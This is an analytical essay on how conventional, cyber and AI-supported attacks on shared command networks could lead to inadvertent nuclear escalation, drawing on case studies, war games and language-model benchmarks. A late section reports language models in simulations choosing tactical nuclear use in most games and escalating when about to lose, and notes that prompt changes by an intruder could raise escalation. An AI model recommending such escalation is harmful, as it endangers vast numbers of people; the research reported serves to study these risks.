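If the initial attack had an even chance of happening, and each later step had an even chance of following from the one before, the chance of nuclear use would be one in 16. Optimists and pessimists mostly agree that shared systems exist but disagree about what frightened leaders would do.

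Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, applied Posen's reasoning to an American campaign in defence of Taiwan. She considered threats to China's nuclear weapons, their delivery vehicles, the conventional forces that protect those vehicles, and the information networks. In *Beijing's Nuclear Option*, her 2018 Foreign Affairs version, she described how a single attack could affect several of these. China's attack submarines and nuclear-armed missile submarines use the same shore transmitters. If American forces bombed the transmitters to break a blockade of Taiwan, Beijing would also lose contact with its missile submarines. American crews might also sink a missile submarine by mistake, or sink the attack submarines escorting it. China then had four missile submarines, so sinking two by mistake would have destroyed half of them.

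China's land-based conventional and nuclear missile units often belong to the same base headquarters and may share command links. Even if the links are separate, the United States might not be able to tell them apart. American attacks on sensors and communications would also make it harder for Chinese leaders to find out what they had lost.

According to Leveringhaus (2017), in *Article Review 85*, Talmadge thought that even intense conventional operations were unlikely to threaten China's intercontinental missiles directly, and that spare command links could prevent a sudden crisis. Talmadge saw the danger in what Chinese leaders might believe. Leveringhaus found this part of the study less developed than the military analysis because its evidence came from the wider community of strategists, not from the leaders who would make the decision.

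Talmadge's historical evidence is China's 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union. Chinese troops ambushed Soviet guards that March, and Moscow responded with veiled nuclear threats it never meant to carry out. Chinese leaders at first dismissed the threats. Later they became convinced on three occasions that a nuclear attack was imminent, and once suspected that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators carried nuclear weapons. They tested a thermonuclear bomb and put their small nuclear force on alert. Leveringhaus points out that historians have not fully explored the archives, and that China was then emerging from the worst of the Cultural Revolution and had been a nuclear power for only five years. The case is still a useful example of leaders who started a conventional fight thinking nuclear weapons were irrelevant and changed their minds within months, though they did not use any.

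Some of the assumptions are out of date because China's nuclear force has grown. *Inadvertent Escalation in Asia*, a 2014 research memo by Norris, considered China a potentially more dangerous case than the Soviet Union because it had far fewer nuclear weapons and they were less likely to survive an attack. The Pentagon estimates that China had more than 600 warheads by 2024, and China has built hundreds of new missile silos. A larger force is harder to disarm, so Chinese leaders should have less reason to panic. But missiles in silos cannot be hidden, and a country that plans to launch them before they are hit depends heavily on its warning sensors and command links.

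The Pentagon's 2019 report on Chinese military power acknowledged that attacks on the command centres of conventional missile forces could degrade China's nuclear command and create "use-or-lose pressures". According to Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, this was the first time the report had acknowledged this, and it gave no guidance for American war planning.

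### When the United States is the target

Posen and Talmadge focused mainly on American attacks on weaker nuclear powers. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) argued that Chinese or Russian attacks on American systems could also cause escalation. Many of the shared systems are in space or far from the likely battlefield, so a war could threaten them without any fighting near the missiles they serve. Acton described three mechanisms of escalation, crisis instability, misinterpreted warning and the damage-limitation window.

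Crisis instability is a state's fear of losing its nuclear weapons before it can use them. It arises only if the state doubts that its forces would survive, a condition that fits China and Russia better than the United States. This fear need not lead a government to fire. Acton and colleagues expected that Russia would first disperse its mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or make nuclear threats, steps that Washington could mistake for preparations to attack.

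Misinterpreted warning can occur even when a state does not fear being disarmed. For example, China might attack American early-warning satellites so that its conventional missiles can get past missile defences in Asia. The same satellites support the defences of the American homeland, so Washington might conclude that China was clearing the way for a limited nuclear strike. This scenario depends on the satellites serving both purposes and on American leaders already finding a Chinese nuclear strike plausible. The American nuclear policy of 2018 threatened a nuclear response to attacks, even non-nuclear ones, on nuclear command and warning systems.

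The damage-limitation window concerns American plans to reduce the harm from a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons and intercepting the rest. These plans need excellent sensors and communications. If an enemy began to destroy those systems, American leaders might feel they had to act at once or lose the option. Acton explained in a later preface that he did not think the plans would work against China or Russia, only that leaders might be reluctant to abandon them, partly because they might not understand how ineffective the plans would be. This mechanism is less likely than misinterpreted warning because it requires leaders to misjudge their own forces as well as the enemy's.

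Cyber operations add other ways to reach a false conclusion. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, identified three:

- A state finds malware in its nuclear network and takes it for a weapon, although its purpose is to collect information.
- Malware meant for conventional systems spreads by accident to nuclear ones.
- A state blames its current enemy for an intrusion by somebody else.

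In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. The White House official Richard Clarke recalled that officials assumed Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

A suspected cyberattack is harder to rule out than a false alarm about missiles, which ends when no missiles arrive. A good cyberattack might leave no trace until a launch failed, so a government that believed its enemy was skilled enough could suspect one without any evidence. Fear of such attacks might also lead a state, in peacetime, to remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of its weapons, or to pre-delegate launch authority to officers who can act without electronic communications. Either step makes it easier to retaliate after losing contact with the capital, but also easier for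 someone to fire by mistake or against orders.

Acton doubts that a cyberattack could permanently shut down a nuclear command system. He thinks it would be a "pause button" at best, since states have several systems and can find non-electronic methods if they have time. Russian experts disagree about the danger. Three of them, including a retired general from the missile forces, have written that Russia's command systems are isolated and probably not vulnerable, though they considered the radio links to warning satellites weaker. Another, Sergey Rogov, called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats because they might paralyse the whole system. If leaders believed this in a crisis, an attack could lead to escalation even if Rogov were wrong.

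### Hubs and shared networks

Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that writers on this subject have overlooked the structure of the networks. In network theory, a node with many links is a hub. The internet has many small nodes and alternative routes, so it can lose a large share of its nodes at random and still work. A network with a few large hubs breaks down after far fewer losses. States still build hubs because they are efficient and easier to control, and a government that wants to prevent an unauthorised launch has good reason to have few nuclear command posts.

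Schneider combines this distinction with a second one, whether nuclear and conventional forces share the network.

| | A few large hubs, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared with conventional forces** | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| **Separate from conventional forces** | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

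Separate hubs make deliberate nuclear use more likely. An attacker who knows that a hub serves only nuclear forces, and that its loss would cripple them for a long time, may be tempted to strike first with nuclear weapons. The hub's owner may fear such a strike and fire early. Schneider mentions North Korea, whose 2022 nuclear law allows a pre-emptive nuclear attack if its leaders judge that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming.

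An attacker has a conventional reason to strike shared hubs and may not realise that they also serve nuclear forces. Posen, Talmadge and Acton worried about this situation. A shared network with many small nodes has no such valuable target, and losing one node does little damage. But it is so complicated that neither side can predict what a cyberattack will do, and an unexpected effect on a weapon or its crew could cause an accident. A separate nuclear network with many routes avoids most of these dangers but is expensive.

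The table's entries are hypotheses, and they are hard to compare because "highest chance" refers to a different kind of nuclear use in each box. A government therefore cannot use the table to judge whether shared hubs are more dangerous overall than separate ones. Schneider also uses "accidental" rather broadly, to include an officer with pre-delegated authority who fires because of a false report. That officer has chosen to fire, so under the stricter definition the case counts as inadvertent escalation.

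Suppose ten conventional units communicate through a single hub, so an attacker who destroys it disconnects them all from one another. The owner then adds a second hub that can handle all the traffic, so the units stay connected if either hub is lost. To save money, the owner also routes orders for a nuclear missile force through the second hub. An attacker who wants to cut off communication between the conventional units must now destroy both hubs, which also breaks a link to the nuclear force.

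Suppose that the attacker goes after every hub the conventional units use and has an 80 percent chance of destroying each one.

| Layout | Chance that all 45 pairs lose contact | Chance of breaking a nuclear link |
|---|---|---|
| One conventional hub | 80% | 0% |
| Two conventional hubs | 64% | 0% |
| One conventional hub and one shared hub | 64% | 80% |
| Three conventional hubs | 51% | 0% |

The shared hub costs less than a separate second hub and protects the conventional units equally well, so a defence ministry that measured only the resilience of its conventional forces would see no difference between the two. An attacker who knows about the nuclear link may leave the shared hub alone, in which case all 45 pairs stay in contact, but an attacker unaware of the link will break the hub four times out of five.

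The owner could also connect every pair of units directly, without hubs. Ten units would need 45 links, and after the loss of one unit the remaining nine would still form 36 working pairs. This network degrades gracefully, but the number of links grows much faster than the number of units, and a hundred units would need 4,950.

### Why AI creates new hubs

For most of the nuclear age, American warning of a missile attack depended on a few satellites that rarely did conventional work. Losing them would have been disastrous, but an adversary was unlikely to attack them by mistake. The United States has since spread the task across numerous sensors, many of which also serve conventional forces. Schneider considers this part of the network quite robust. An attacker would need a separate way into each type of sensor, and software can compare the sensors' reports, discard one that does not match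 the others and fill some of the gaps when a sensor fails.

Machine learning works on large collections of data in a common format, so a military that uses it gathers its sensor reports in a small number of processing centres and cloud databases. The Pentagon's Maven system is built this way. These centres are harder to replace than the many sensors that feed them. They process reports of both tank columns and nuclear missiles, and pass on what each user needs. An enemy in a limited conventional war would have good reason to attack such a centre, and doing so could leave the other side unable to see a nuclear attack coming. A government that feared this might put its nuclear forces on alert, or delegate authority to use them, before any such attack.

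Shanahan (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI can affect nuclear decisions from outside the nuclear command system. Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into that system. But the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, which exchange information with a very large number of conventional sensors and networks. An error by an image-recognition model or in a language model's summary could pass through several of these systems and reach a president as an established fact. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement does not cover the analysis that leaders read before deciding.

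### Why false data may be worse than silence

Schneider considers attacks that corrupt data more dangerous than attacks that shut down a centre. A shutdown is obvious, and staff can switch to generators, spare equipment or another centre. The disruption would probably be short, so it would mainly help an attacker ready to strike during it. Corrupted data can mislead staff for hours and, once they notice it, make them distrust the whole system. The more complicated the software, the harder it is to tell which reports are still reliable.

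In the example with ten units, disabling the hub cuts contact between all 45 pairs, and the units know it. If an attacker corrupts the hub's data instead, the units stay in contact but all share the same false information. A second hub protects the network against loss of contact, but it protects against false data only if it gets its information independently. If it copies its data from the first hub, it spreads the error further.

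Schneider also ranks data manipulation as the worst threat because she expects it to become easier. She thinks attacks on central command posts carry the greatest danger of deliberate nuclear use, but that these posts are also the hardest targets to break into. The Stuxnet virus, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed, is an early example of data manipulation from outside the nuclear-weapons field. It damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant while the monitoring equipment displayed normal readings.

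It is less clear that distrust leads to nuclear use. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated American missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the warning as a false alarm, partly because he did not trust the new system. *False alarms and incidents* (Podvig, 2025) treats this and the Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in January 1995 as the two most prominent early-warning events in the Soviet and Russian record. Schneider herself notes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, and participants in experiments on hacked nuclear command have also tended to hold back. But Petrov was judging a warning in peacetime, and an officer who received a similar one after a week of bombing would have less reason to dismiss it.

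### Russian radars and a Pakistani air base

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian early-warning radar sites. The first was at Armavir, in southern Russia. The Arms Control Association dates the launch to 22 May, while RFE/RL and Bloomberg's *Ukraine Says It Struck Anti-Missile Defense Radar in Russia* (2024) give 23 May. The station has two Voronezh-DM radars with a range of about 6,000 kilometres, and satellite images confirmed damage to at least one. On 26 May another drone reached the radar near Orsk, more than 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian territory, but it is unclear whether it did much damage.

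Bloomberg's source in Ukrainian intelligence called Armavir a tactical military target. The radar may have helped Russia track the American-supplied ATACMS missiles that Ukraine was firing at Crimea, but Ukraine's motive is not certain. The station was also part of Russia's nuclear warning system. The nuclear policy that Russia published in 2020 allowed nuclear use in response to attacks on critical military sites whose loss would undermine its ability to retaliate.

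Moscow had not commented officially when Bloomberg published its report on 25 May. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator and former head of the space agency, blamed the United States. An unnamed American official said that damage to such radars could hurt strategic stability between Washington and Moscow, the Arms Control Association reported. The White House was then considering whether to let Ukraine use American weapons against forces inside Russia. Despite the concern about the radars, it soon accepted more risk by allowing attacks on Russian units that were striking from across the border.

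India's strike on Pakistan's Nur Khan air base came closer to nuclear decision-makers. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April 2025, India bombed sites in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries exchanged drone and missile attacks. On 10 May, India hit several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, a centre for military transport and aerial refuelling. The New York Times reported that day that the base is also a short distance from the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages and guards Pakistan's nuclear weapons. A former American official told the newspaper that Pakistan most feared the decapitation of its nuclear command, and that it could have read the strike as a warning that India was able to do this.

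Pakistan responded with conventional attacks on Indian bases. Its military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that decides on nuclear weapons, but the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, then denied that one had taken place or was planned. President Trump announced a ceasefire the same day. In July Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said in an interview that the military had had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the missile approaching Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. Sanaullah has a political interest in making India look reckless, so the figure may be unreliable, but missile flight times between the two countries are short and leave little time to identify a warhead.

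### Restraint, limited damage or luck

Nobody used a nuclear weapon after any of these attacks. This rules out the crudest version of the argument, that any strike on a nuclear warning site or near a nuclear headquarters sets off a nuclear response.

Limited damage explains much of this restraint. The radars at Armavir and Orsk face south, away from the Arctic route that American land-based missiles would take, and Russia had other radars and its own warning satellites. No public evidence suggests that the strike on Nur Khan damaged the nuclear headquarters or its links. In both countries, escalation stopped at the second step of the chain because the nuclear forces could still retaliate. Talmadge and Acton would also expect restraint under those conditions.

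The attacker's identity also mattered. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia could not mistake its drones for the start of a Ukrainian nuclear attack, though it might have suspected an American one. The United States was in a similar position when Iran, which also has no nuclear weapons, struck the American early-warning radar in Qatar. India does have nuclear weapons, so its strike on Nur Khan is a better test of whether a state will mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear attack. Pakistan is also openly prepared to use nuclear weapons first, yet its leaders replied with conventional weapons. This is evidence of restraint, although the ceasefire came so soon that they never had to decide how to respond to a second or third such strike.

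With only three cases, luck is hard to rule out. If each attack had carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of avoiding it in all three would still have been 0.9³, or about 73 percent. At a 1 percent risk per attack, it would have been 97 percent. The absence of nuclear use therefore only slightly favors the lower estimate. Even the lower risk would add up in a long campaign. Fifty such strikes at 1 percent each would carry a total risk of about 40 percent if the risks were independent. In practice they would not be, because leaders might get used to the attacks or find each loss more alarming than the last.

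Optimists can cite a longer record of strikes. Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* notes that attacks by the United States and others on weapons that could carry nuclear or conventional warheads have not caused a nuclear war. Few of those strikes hit a country that had nuclear warheads to put on the weapons, so the record is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper argues more convincingly that shared systems make it harder for an attacker to plan a disarming strike and may produce "deterrence through entanglement", in which leaders decide that hitting those systems is too risky. In the hub example, such an attacker leaves the second hub alone.

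In a reply that the firm Arcanum republished as *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), Dennis Blair, a former commander of American forces in the Pacific, rejected Talmadge's picture of a war in which the United States immediately begins a full-scale air and missile campaign against military targets in China. He thought the threshold for nuclear use between the two countries was very high and the chance of crossing it very small. Chinese strategists have also tended not to worry much about the danger, partly because China has backup command links.

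Talmadge raises the same objection as AirSea Battle's supporters to sparing bases on the Chinese mainland. She also doubts that either government wants to remove the ambiguity. Beijing may think the risk of nuclear war keeps the United States from attacking, while Washington may see an advantage in China's fear of losing its nuclear weapons. Both could be right about the ambiguity's effect before a war and still regret keeping it afterwards. Deterrence through entanglement also works only if the attacker knows which systems are shared, but governments keep much of that information secret.

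Acton and colleagues argue that leaders who think inadvertent escalation is unlikely take fewer precautions in peacetime and are more inclined to assume the worst about ambiguous events in wartime. This is plausible, but the three attacks of 2024 and 2025 do not support it very well, because Russian and Pakistani leaders faced ambiguous events and did not act on the worst interpretation.

Bowen (2025) argues in *Threading the Needle* that a nuclear state can sometimes use limited conventional success to coerce a nuclear rival, but that staying below the rival's threshold for nuclear use makes military success harder to achieve. The rival can make it harder still by adopting a nuclear posture that threatens early use. Keeping an attack on a command network limited would mean leaving some valuable hubs in operation because they might carry nuclear traffic. Chinese textbooks and American plans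 for blinding an adversary both call for disabling valuable hubs.

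## War games and surveys that test hacked or AI-supported command

No nuclear-armed government is known to have lost its command network in a war, so researchers have studied how leaders might behave by putting people in invented crises and recording their choices. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes one of the largest of these experiments, a war game that 580 people played between 2018 and 2020. The game tested whether the threat of a cyberattack on nuclear command would push leaders towards using nuclear weapons.

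### A cyber weapon against nuclear command

The players formed 115 teams of four to six people, each acting as the cabinet of a country called Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, is equally strong, and both have nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in the Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State. It then declares the region its own and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario and chose actions from a list that ran from economic incentives to nuclear attack. Nobody played Other State, so every team faced the same problem, and no team found out how its plan would have turned out.

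Each team also learned from one handout whether it had an exploit, a way into Other State's nuclear command system that would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons, and from another whether Our State's system had a vulnerability that would let Other State do the same to Our State. The handouts described both attacks in almost identical wording. Either attack would probably work, but nobody knew how long its effect would last. The researchers assigned the four possible combinations at random.

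| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert (uprising) | Planned a cyberattack on the rival's nuclear command (invasion) | Used nuclear weapons (invasion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Just over 30%, both groups without an exploit combined | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | See above | 0% |

Most teams were cautious. During the uprising, they relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations, and none used nuclear weapons. After the invasion, 85 percent of teams ordered air attacks and 81 percent put nuclear forces on alert, but only 37 percent invaded in return and 9 percent used nuclear weapons.

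No team with a vulnerability and no exploit used nuclear weapons, though these teams should have used them most often if the fear of losing the weapons made leaders fire early. Judging by the percentages, five teams with only an exploit and three with both used nuclear weapons. If exploits had made no difference, the chance that all eight would be among the 50 teams with an exploit would have been about 0.4 percent. The result for teams with only a vulnerability is less conclusive, because just 23 of them played the invasion scenario. Even if such teams used nuclear weapons in 12 percent of games, there would be about a one in 20 chance of seeing no nuclear use in 23 games.

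After the invasion, 43 teams wrote plans for counterforce, meaning attacks on the enemy's nuclear weapons. Twenty relied on the cyberattack, 19 combined it with other means such as air strikes or special forces, and four did not use it. Players considered the exploit covert and less escalatory than bombing. They also thought bombing Other State's nuclear weapons would be much safer if the exploit first kept it from launching for a while. One team planned to disable the nuclear command system, destroy the weapons with conventional strikes, retake the lost territory and force a surrender.

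Schneider and colleagues call this overconfidence. Using the exploit does not by itself show overconfidence, because those teams had read that it would probably work. But players with a vulnerability read nearly the same words and often played down the danger. Some planned to repair the weakness, although the handout gave them no way to do so. The teams without an exploit provide even stronger evidence. Nearly a third of them still included a cyberattack on nuclear command in their invasion plans, and some based the whole plan on a weapon that nobody had told them they had.

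By contrast, among players whose team had a vulnerability and no exploit, 60 percent said after the uprising scenario that the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear use, and 48 percent said so after the invasion scenario. No team cited fear of hacking in its plan as a reason to fire. Several players said they doubted their weapons would work at all, which may be why the pressure to "use or lose" never built up. Leaders feel that pressure only if they believe their weapons work now but may not work later. If they suspect that the enemy has already disabled the weapons, they gain nothing by hurrying.

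Conventional forces, by contrast, can usually tell that their systems still work before an expected attack. A missile battery commander who expects jamming tonight can see that the launchers and radios work this afternoon. The game is therefore weak evidence against the capability/vulnerability paradox, in which a force that depends on its network is tempted to strike while the network still works.

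Vulnerable teams also took precautions that created new dangers. Some automated nuclear retaliation or planned a "dead hand", an arrangement that launches weapons even if the leaders are dead or cut off. One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability pre-delegated authority to lower commanders, who were to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the nuclear command system. The team planned to tell Other State about this.

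That order could make a hack the cause of a nuclear war, which is alarming given how the teams with exploits behaved. A government that attacks nuclear command because it thinks this is the quiet option could set off the launch it was trying to prevent. The game could not test this, because the teams with exploits never played against the teams with dead hands. It measured how leaders plan under the threat of an attack, but nobody in it had to react to one.

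The researchers deliberately made the exploit stronger than a real one is likely to be. It could shut down a whole nuclear command system, which they thought improbable unless a state had built a very centralised one with few backups. The vulnerable teams showed restraint despite this extreme weakness, which makes that finding more convincing. But the teams with exploits may have acted more boldly than a real government would, since a government unsure that its exploit would work might plan more carefully.

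### Fighting a rival whose AI is unknown

Before these results appeared, RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) recommended testing new weapons and operating concepts for their potential to escalate a conflict, and running more war games to do so. Deterrence has mostly consisted of people trying to understand other people. When both sides use AI, people also have to understand machines, and the machines may have to interpret signals that humans meant for each other.

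Three years later, the Futures Lab at CSIS tried this as an experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Stability*. Its 29 players, each with at least ten years in national security, acted for Green State in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State, over a small ally of Green's. The researchers randomly split them into two groups. One had an intelligence estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how it was used. Everything else was the same, including Purple's moves, which the researchers had scripted so the crisis always got worse.

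In the first round, players chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second, Purple fired 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in the allied country. Half got through, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the third, Purple attacked much more widely, hitting Green's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites. After each attack, players picked a military response and the layer of Purple's command network it should affect: sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or weapons.

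Knowing about Purple's AI made no significant difference to the players' overall strategy in the first round or to their later estimates of the nuclear risk, but it did affect how they fought in the third round. Players who understood Purple's AI chose limited strikes that left a way out. Those who did not struck harder, though still without nuclear weapons, hoping to end the fighting sooner.

The two groups also discussed different targets, although the difference in their choices was not statistically significant. Players who knew about the AI were drawn to Purple's decision-making layer, because slowing or confusing it might give human leaders time to think. They were warier of targeting the data centres that process information for it. These often share sites with civilian power and telecommunications, so an attack could kill civilians and look like the start of a war on the population.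 Players who knew little preferred to destroy weapons, which they could identify.

Some players worried that cutting Purple's links might make its bad algorithms worse, a risk that arises only with AI-supported command. A model that no longer receives fresh data can go on giving advice based on old data. Jensen and his co-authors at CSIS add that an enemy who blinds a state to win a conventional battle may set off that state's dead hand. They want intelligence agencies to find out where rivals use AI, so that planners know which parts of a network to leave alone.

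The advice is sensible, but it comes mainly from the players' conversations, and 29 people are too few to support many statistical conclusions. With about 14 in each group, a comparison would miss a true difference of 30 percentage points more than half the time, so a finding of "no significant effect" is weak evidence that there was none. The one significant result could also be luck, because CSIS describes about six comparisons, and at the usual threshold of 5 percent, six independent tests would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. The players in each room had also been talking to one another, so their choices were not really separate observations.

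A larger game supports the finding that players care more about the other government than about its machines. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, recruited 214 experts in 48 teams to advise an American president during a confrontation with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. They varied the accuracy of a new AI weapon and the training of its crew, but neither affected the rules the teams recommended for using the weapon. In the second move, the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members, whatever the team had recommended. The teams' choices then depended on whether China seemed to want a bigger fight.

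Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes a similar game that he played at Stanford's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025. His group played Chinese military leaders who had to decide whether to switch on an AI system that coordinated a whole fleet's defences and had been 95 percent accurate in tests. Every group insisted that a human approve each shot, however dangerous the crisis became. In the script, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed American personnel.

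Players in these games were thus reluctant to hand control to AI while they could still communicate with their forces, which is reassuring about how a crisis might begin. The choice is harder for a fleet that has lost its link to headquarters, because there may be nobody to approve the shots. Some teams in the hacking game faced a version of that choice in advance and chose automation for nuclear weapons, where the consequences would be far worse.

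### Why hacking has seldom led to violence

Outside war games, states have hacked one another for decades without much escalation. Schneider and colleagues review case studies, experiments and earlier games, and report little or no evidence that cyber operations increase violence within crises. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness similarly found, in a dataset of cyber incidents between rival states, that governments rarely responded with force.

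Surveys suggest one reason. In an experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that caused similar harm by different means. People were less willing to retaliate with military force after a cyberattack than after a conventional one. They seemed to see a threshold between hacking and bombing, even when the harm was similar. This fits the subjective thresholds described in *Dangerous Thresholds*, though the respondents were members of the public with no responsibility for responding to attacks.

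Researchers offer other explanations. A government can ignore an attack that its public has not noticed more easily than it can ignore a burning airfield. An attacker who is unsure what a cyber weapon will do, or whether the victim can retaliate in kind, has a reason to hold back. Hacking a well-defended system is also harder than early writers on cyberwar expected, and most operations do too little damage to justify a war.

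It is uncertain how much of this applies to a wartime attack on a command network. The datasets cover operations that governments chose to carry out, presumably because they expected to get away with them. If leaders avoid the most dangerous operations, a long record without escalation shows only that the operations they allowed were fairly safe. Schneider and colleagues note that no large dataset of attacks on nuclear command systems exists.

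Hacking also serves a different purpose in war than in peacetime, when a state often hacks because it does not want to bomb and the victim can spend weeks investigating. A wartime hack may prepare for missile strikes that arrive the same night. The 19 teams that combined an exploit with strikes on nuclear weapons used it this way, and their victim would have had little reason to see the hack as a milder alternative to force.

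Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared cyberattacks with the fighting in Ukraine from 2014 and in Syria, and found that the hacking had little visible effect on the battlefield. But much of it was low-level disruption, well short of disabling a headquarters. And once two armies are fighting, a cyberattack may add little to the outrage that casualties already cause. The wartime record is a reason to doubt that hacking provokes people much, but it does not settle what happens when leaders can no longer see what is happening or give orders.

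The peacetime record of hacking may even encourage risk-taking. Players in the hacking game often said they had attacked nuclear command because a cyberattack seemed less escalatory. Real officials could draw the same conclusion from twenty years of hacking and apply it to nuclear command, for which there is no such record.

### Language models as players and advisers

Researchers can run many more games when language models play the leaders, though the results have varied widely. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) set three leading models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, but full-scale nuclear war was rare. No model gave in or withdrew, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 won none of its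 games without a deadline and 75 percent of those with one, and became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to lose. This behaviour resembles the first-strike incentive, because a leader who expects to lose a command network also faces a deadline.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put single multiple-choice questions to eight models and got much milder answers than Payne did. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its responses to escalation scenarios, and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. Part of the difference arises because each of Payne's games involved many decisions. The games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions, so a 2 percent chance at each decision would produce nuclear use in 47 percent of games (1 − 0.98³¹). Reaching 95 percent would require a chance of about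 9 percent per decision. The models were therefore more aggressive in Payne's crises, but the difference per decision is smaller than the difference between the headline figures.

A staff officer who asks such a model the same question twice may also get different answers. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the same model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of the time, on average) than when advising the United States (10 percent).

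Small changes in instructions can reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, adapted an earlier game by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models tested had tended to escalate. They used one small model, whose average escalation score fell by 48 percent when they made its answers less random and by 57 percent when they told it to think about de-escalation first. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But they added fewer than 50 words to the prompt, and an intruder may be able to increase escalation just as easily.

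In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct*, a simulated conflict over Taiwan, human players kept escalating while the AI played defensively. The AI players in a game that League and Dawson (2026) describe in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* also avoided war at first. Lamparth and colleagues found that language models matched their human teams on roughly half of the 21 possible actions, or more with the oldest model. But the models' choices changed little whether the researchers described the people being simulated as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. Simulations like these provide some evidence of what an AI adviser might recommend, but they are a poor guide to how a frightened cabinet would act.

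Few of these experiments damage the information the model receives, but *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does. It gave nine models 136 tactical problems based on real conflicts since 1945, first complete and then with a share of sentences missing or replaced by contradictory reports. Other language models scored the answers from 0 to 1, using checklists written with military lawyers.

| Information given to the best model | Score |
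|---|---|
| Complete | 0.84 |
| 40 percent missing | 0.74 |
| 40 percent contradictory | 0.48 |

The best model lost more than three times as many points from contradictory reports as from missing ones. This supports the view that corrupted data is more dangerous to AI-supported command than missing data, at least for the quality of tactical decisions. The test did not measure escalation. Some of the tested models also did the scoring, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

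Another part of the benchmark is more directly relevant to lost communications, because a unit that can't reach a data centre has to run whatever model fits on its own computer. Li and colleagues tested three small models on a laptop. The models scored between 0.17 and 0.22 for decision quality and followed the laws of war in only 31 to 39 percent of the relevant choices, compared with 92 percent for the best large model. Compressing the small models further to save memory lowered their compliance to between 7.5 and 14.5 percent. Newer small models may do better. But if these figures are even roughly right, an attack that cuts a unit off from its data centre could leave it with an adviser that makes worse plans and more often recommends hitting protected sites. A force that wants to keep operating safely after losing its connection might do better with no AI than with a weak one.

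Researchers can also test models with the incomplete information available during a real war, instead of deleting sentences. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes a test in which models assessed the 2026 war in the Middle East using only what was public at each moment. They reasoned better about logistics and economics than about politics among several governments. A cut-off headquarters would need the most help with politics, because it would be guessing what the enemy intends.

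### What the players never lost

Most players in these games came from one side of the rivalries that worry researchers. In the hacking game, 71 percent were American, and the rest came from more than 30 countries, including India and Pakistan but not China or Russia. CSIS also wanted more players from outside the United States. Chinese officers trained in a centralised system might pre-delegate less than these players did, or fear a decapitation strike more.

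The war game did not put players' families at risk or deprive players of sleep, as a real crisis could, but Schneider and colleagues argue that a three-hour team game is still more absorbing than a questionnaire. When they ran the scenario in both formats, 97.5 percent of online game players answered the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 73 percent of survey respondents. Teammates also restrained players in a way that a survey cannot capture. One player, acting as head of the executive, pushed for nuclear use and wrote that the team had "overruled and impeached" them. That restraint might be missing after an attack on a real capital if too few colleagues survived to overrule a leader.

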